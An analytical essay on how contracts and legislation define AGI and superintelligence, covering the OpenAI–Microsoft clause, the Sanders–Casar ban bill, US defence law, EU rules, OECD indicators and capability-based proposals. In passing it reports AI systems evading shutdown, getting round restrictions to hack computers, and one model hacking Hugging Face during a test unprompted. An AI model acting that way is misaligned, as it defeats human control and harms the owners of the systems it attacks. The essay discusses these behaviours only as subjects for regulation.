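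A speed limit works fairly well as a legal threshold because a camera can measure speed, drivers who want to avoid a fine have to slow down (at least near the camera), and faster cars do more damage. A law against dangerous driving is closer to what people care about but harder to apply, so many countries have both. Legal texts about advanced AI also mix numbers with broad descriptions, and the texts most like a speed limit don't mention AGI.

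### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Its licence covered only pre-AGI technology. OpenAI described AGI in the words of its Charter, and its board would decide when the company had achieved it. OpenAI wanted to keep any investor from controlling a technology that it thought should benefit everyone, but the clause also let OpenAI end Microsoft's rights by announcing that it had achieved AGI.

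The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have reached AGI once it had systems capable of earning the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion in total. The test is harder to check than a dollar figure suggests, because the capability to earn that much is a forecast, and the two companies would have had reason to forecast differently. The test also has little to do with generality. A narrow system that was extremely good at choosing advertisements might pass, and a system as capable as any scientist might never pass if the company gave it away. The test makes more sense as a guarantee that investors would get their money before their rights ran out.

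In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run to 2032 and include models developed after AGI, so a declaration could no longer cut it short. Three things still depended on the panel's decision: OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end by 2030 in any case.

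A panel takes the decision away from the parties, but it needs criteria, and OpenAI and Microsoft announced no members, tests or definition. Independent experts could have disagreed in the same way as Gary Marcus and the philosophers who think AGI is already here. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue. If that revenue were $30 billion a year, a verdict one year earlier that AGI had been reached would have saved OpenAI $6 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount.

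On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who has followed the clause on his blog. They abandoned both two months later. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* states that its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft (2026) published the same terms, which keep its licence until 2032 but make it non-exclusive. Both companies cited greater predictability as a benefit. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) interpret the phrase about technology progress as ending the AGI clause.

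| Terms | How the parties would establish AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board decides | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023, as reported | Systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Revenue share, cloud exclusivity, access to research methods |
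| April 2026 | No procedure needed | No payments |

Four months after the April amendment, Greg Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived, and no payments changed. Under the October terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to ask whether he was speaking for OpenAI.

Dates are easy to check and almost impossible to manipulate, so they are much better triggers than AGI for deciding who pays whom. But they don't serve the original clause's aim, because a date doesn't indicate whether a technology has become too powerful for one investor to control. The companies avoided defining AGI mostly by giving up the aim that had required a definition.

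### A ban on superintelligence and its precursors

A bad definition of AGI is harder to fix in a criminal law than in a contract, which two companies can renegotiate in a few months. The law also applies to people who never agreed to the definition.

On 3 September 2026, the same day Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to outlaw artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined artificial superintelligence as any system that could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a wide range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

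The Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines "superintelligence" more broadly than most people do, because its wording covers machines that only match people. That is closer to Shane Legg's minimal AGI, and if Chen and colleagues are right about current language models, the act would have banned systems already on sale. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, came out against the proposal the same day. He supported a federal AI agency and thought a temporary pause might be necessary, but opposed a permanent ban.

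The definition was narrower by 23 September, when Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate. The sponsors' press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Dropping "match" excludes systems that are only as good as people, but the description still doesn't specify which people. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, takes the term to mean surpassing the smartest people alive. If a court compared a system with an ordinary adult instead, it might decide that the best current models qualify.

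The bill's broadest provision covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including for use inside a company. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The others include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and improving the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* ("US Democrats plan bill to ban super AI permanently, with up to 20 years in prison as for nuclear weapons").

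Definitions of AGI by combined features join their items with "and", while this list joins them with "or". Suppose that each of six traits occurs in one system out of ten, independently of the others. The share of systems with at least one trait is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

while only one system in a million has all six. The figures are invented, and real traits tend to occur together, but a list joined by "or" always covers at least as much as the same list joined by "and". Each trait added to it makes the law broader.

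Reason's main criticism is that the list already covers existing systems. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the list. Reason also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was being used in research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but, as Reason notes, the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

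A press release is not the text of a law, and a defence lawyer could argue that automating "the process" of research means automating all of it. Current agents can't do that, since expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote in a study by Kapoor and colleagues. Still, the criticism seems right to the extent that no developer of a leading model could safely assume the ban didn't cover it. This uncertainty is a serious defect in a criminal law whose penalties apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations and go up to 20 years in prison. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to know what they forbid.

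Sanders and Casar might reply that they want to cover current systems because those systems are dangerous, but a separate part of the bill already does much of this. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would stop companies from training or modifying any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. The department's secretary would adjust the figure every year. During the pause, nobody could deploy an unreleased system, but released ones could apparently stay in use. The ban on precursors would make it illegal even to possess a system with a listed trait.

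Both versions of the bill are in committee. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. *Reason* points out that the longer bill uses that term only once and does not define it.

The week Sanders introduced the bill, President Trump told the United Nations that American government documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" made intelligence sound fake, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. An agency that followed that instruction would call even a spam filter super intelligence. A court would apply the bill's own definition, so the new name would not affect what was legal under the bill, but it could affect how a law that left the term undefined was read.

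### AGI in American defence law

Congress has put the term "artificial general intelligence" into law without defining it. In July 2025, U.S. Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604*, a bill to set up a Pentagon committee on AGI. It defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks in defined domains.

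The word "potential" makes this definition cover proto-AGI, in the ancestor sense, as much as AGI. A system could qualify before it matched people at anything, if experts thought it eventually would. Like most of its kind, the definition does not specify which people or which tasks.

The annual defence act that became law that December included a closely similar committee under a broader name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives the full text, which mentions AGI several times but doesn't define it. The section defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", whereas Rounds's bill had defined AGI and "innovation ecosystem". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) explained AGI using a description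 from IBM, under which an AGI matches people at *any* task, while Rounds's bill had required it to match them only at most tasks.

The committee has to make policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. Under a strictly literal reading, the duty would stop covering a system as soon as it existed. The word "approach" also covers proto-AGI without naming it, but the text does not specify how close to AGI a system has to come.

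Leaving the term undefined probably does little harm here. The committee must study the subject, plan for it and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the section expires at the end of that year. No company gains or loses a right if the committee includes too many systems. A vague term may even help the committee by letting it study whatever seems important. The lack of a definition would become a problem if a later law used the same term to decide who needed a licence.

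### The European Union's stand-ins

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models" instead of AGI. It defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition sets no minimum level of skill beyond "competently" and does not compare the model with a person.

"Significant generality" is about as hard to check as AGI, so in July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a more practical criterion. A model presumably counts as general-purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

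- its developers used more than 10²³ computing operations to train it
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video

A common rule of thumb for the first condition is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. The smaller version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, has 8 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

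6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³

This is seven times the threshold, for a model small enough to run on a good laptop.

This is a definition by combined features in form, because a model must meet two conditions. One concerns the kinds of content the model can produce, which is part of multimodality. But a model needs to produce only one of those kinds, so a text-only model can qualify. The Commission reasons that models that generate language can usually do a wider range of things than others. The definition does not require memory, reasoning or learning after release.

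The two conditions are only evidence of generality, and other evidence can outweigh them. The guidelines give the example of a model built only to transcribe speech. It generates text and might have used 10²⁴ operations in training, but it isn't general-purpose because it does only a narrow set of tasks. A model below the compute threshold can also turn out to be unusually general. So the Commission uses the threshold for ordinary cases and the broad legal definition for exceptions.

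Training computation is easy to check, because developers record it and outsiders can often estimate it. It is also hard to game as long as strong models need a lot of it. Its weakness is that the same amount of computation produces more capable models as training methods improve. A model trained with 10²³ operations in 2028 will probably do much more than one trained with the same amount in 2025. The criterion also ignores what developers build around the model. Two companies could build very different agents from the same weights, with only one agent having a month of stored notes and permission to spend money, and the training figure would be identical.

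The provider of a model above the lower line has fairly light duties, such as writing technical documentation, having a copyright policy and summarising the training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Being slightly wrong about the lower line therefore matters much less than being wrong about a ban.

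### Scales and overlaps

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, took a different approach in its AI capability indicators of June 2025. They describe AI on nine scales:

- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition and critical thinking
- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- manipulation of objects
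- robotic intelligence

Each scale has five levels, and the fifth is equivalent to human ability. In the first ratings, the systems of late 2024 scored no higher than level 3 on any of the nine scales. Those ratings are two years old, and several must be too low by now.

The OECD's indicators are meant to help governments plan. An education ministry, for example, could compare the levels with what different jobs demand and decide what schools should teach. The indicators have no total score and no level at which a system becomes an AGI, so nobody can gain or avoid anything by falling on one side of a threshold. They include physical skills, which most AI researchers leave out of AGI. They also put knowledge, learning and memory on one scale, where enormous knowledge can hide poor retention, as it can under DeepMind's memory faculty.

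Anthony Aguirre, who wrote Metaculus's question about weakly general AI, has proposed something closer to a law. In *Keep the Future Human*, he reads AGI as *autonomous* general intelligence and sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, because they could replace people and act against them. AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely capable, but it is narrow and does not act autonomously.

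Aguirre's rules become stricter as a system combines more of the three properties. A system strong in one would face light rules that depend on its use. If it were strong in two, its developers would have to register the training and show before release that the risk of major harm was low. If it were strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve their safety plans before training began, and they would be strictly liable, paying for harm even if they had been careful. Aguirre would also cap computation for any system at 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ per second for running it, until governments agreed internationally to lift the cap.

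Aguirre's definition combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which matches a worry about control. A developer can avoid the strictest rules by building a system that is general and intelligent but can't act without a person, which is the kind of tool Aguirre wants companies to build. However, a customer can restore much of the missing autonomy by wrapping the model in a harness that calls it repeatedly. A law based on this definition would therefore need something like the phrase about easy modification in the first summary from Sanders and Casar. It would also need tests for "high", which the definition lacks.

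### One agent under each text

A hypothetical product shows how much these texts differ. Suppose a company sells an office agent whose model took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It reads text and images, understands speech, and answers in writing or speech. It keeps notes for months and uses them well. It does most office tasks without help, about as well as an average office worker, and engineers at AI companies use it to write and test code.

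| Text | Does it cover the agent? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported OpenAI–Microsoft profit test | No | The agent can't earn $100 billion |
| Expert panel of October 2025 | Probably not | Average office work falls short of the Charter, but the panel's definition was never public |
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September | Probably yes | The agent matches people across a broad range of tasks |
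| Sanders–Casar definition, 23 September | Probably not | The agent doesn't exceed ordinary workers |
| List of precursor traits | Disputed | Whether its help to engineers "greatly" accelerates research |
| Pause in the House bill | No | Training used less than 10²⁵ operations |
| Rounds's bill of July 2025 | Probably yes | The agent has the potential to match people at most cognitive tasks |
| Defence act, section 1535 | The committee may study it | AGI has no definition |
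| EU criterion for general-purpose models | Yes, for the model inside it | More than 10²³ operations, and it generates language |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | No, but the Commission could still designate the model | Training used less than 10²⁵ operations |
| OECD indicators | They rate it without a verdict | Nine separate levels |
| Aguirre's overlap | Yes, in the second-strictest or strictest of the three groups | Whether average skill counts as high intelligence |

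The answers range from a clear yes to a clear no, and they would vary just as much if everyone agreed on what the agent can do. Much of this variation is reasonable, since a rule requiring a copyright policy should cover more systems than a rule that imposes prison sentences.

If the agent loses its notes, it forgets everything between sessions. By Hendrycks and colleagues' account, it then lacks perhaps the most important thing separating current AI from AGI. Yet hardly any row of the table clearly changes, and only the OECD mentions memory by name. The loss might indirectly affect the tests that involve matching people, because a worker who forgets every meeting is worse at many jobs, but someone would have to make that argument.

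Suppose instead that the company keeps the notes and trains a new model with ten times as much computation, but the agent performs exactly as before. The House bill's pause and the EU presumption of systemic risk would now both apply. If the company achieved expert performance without using more computation, those two rows would stay the same and several others would change. Stand-ins for ability, such as computation, therefore fail in different cases from definitions by ability, which is a reason for a law to use one as a check on the other.

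### Regulating the dangers by name

Many people think laws should not mention AGI or superintelligence. Raus argues that no technical, scientific or legal definition settles when superintelligence has arrived, and that a ban based on the term would stop AI models from improving at all. He prefers enforcing existing laws against fraud, hacking, theft of intellectual property and breaches of privacy, and writing narrow new rules where those laws have gaps.

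A stricter version names specific dangerous capabilities. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute on 4 December 2026, focuses on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and systems that evade human control. It would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed such systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Aguirre, who proposed the overlap of three properties, co-founded the institute.

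There is a strong case for laws and policies that name specific dangerous capabilities instead of AGI. Testers can give a model a well-defended practice network and see whether it breaks in, without deciding whether it is generally intelligent. OpenAI did something like this when it judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. This approach also covers narrow systems, such as a program that could only design toxins, which would be dangerous but meet no definition of AGI. And governments could act now, without waiting for philosophers and chief executives to agree on what AGI means.

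People who want a broader rule can reply that a list contains only the dangers somebody has thought of, and a general system is worrying partly because it can do things nobody listed. Existing laws are also hard to apply to Raus's own example, in which OpenAI's model hacked Hugging Face during a test. American law on computer hacking mostly punishes people who break in knowingly or on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI had told the model to do it. The model can't be convicted either. And a fine or a lawsuit would come after the harm, which is too late if the harm is an epidemic.

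A rule that names a capability can still be vague. Much of the trouble with the Sanders–Casar list came from one named capability, the ability to "greatly accelerate" AI research. A rule needs a test with a stated result to be precise, and testers are much closer to having one for breaking into networks than for speeding up research.

One way around this is to regulate what a company does with a system. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes an outline for legislation that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on 30 November 2026. The outline includes risk assessments before training, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Casar replied that slowing down is not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans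 to control. An inspector could check the waiting period in a company's records without deciding whether the model "automates" research. But somebody would still have to define "powerful", and companies would have a reason to describe their best new model as a minor update.
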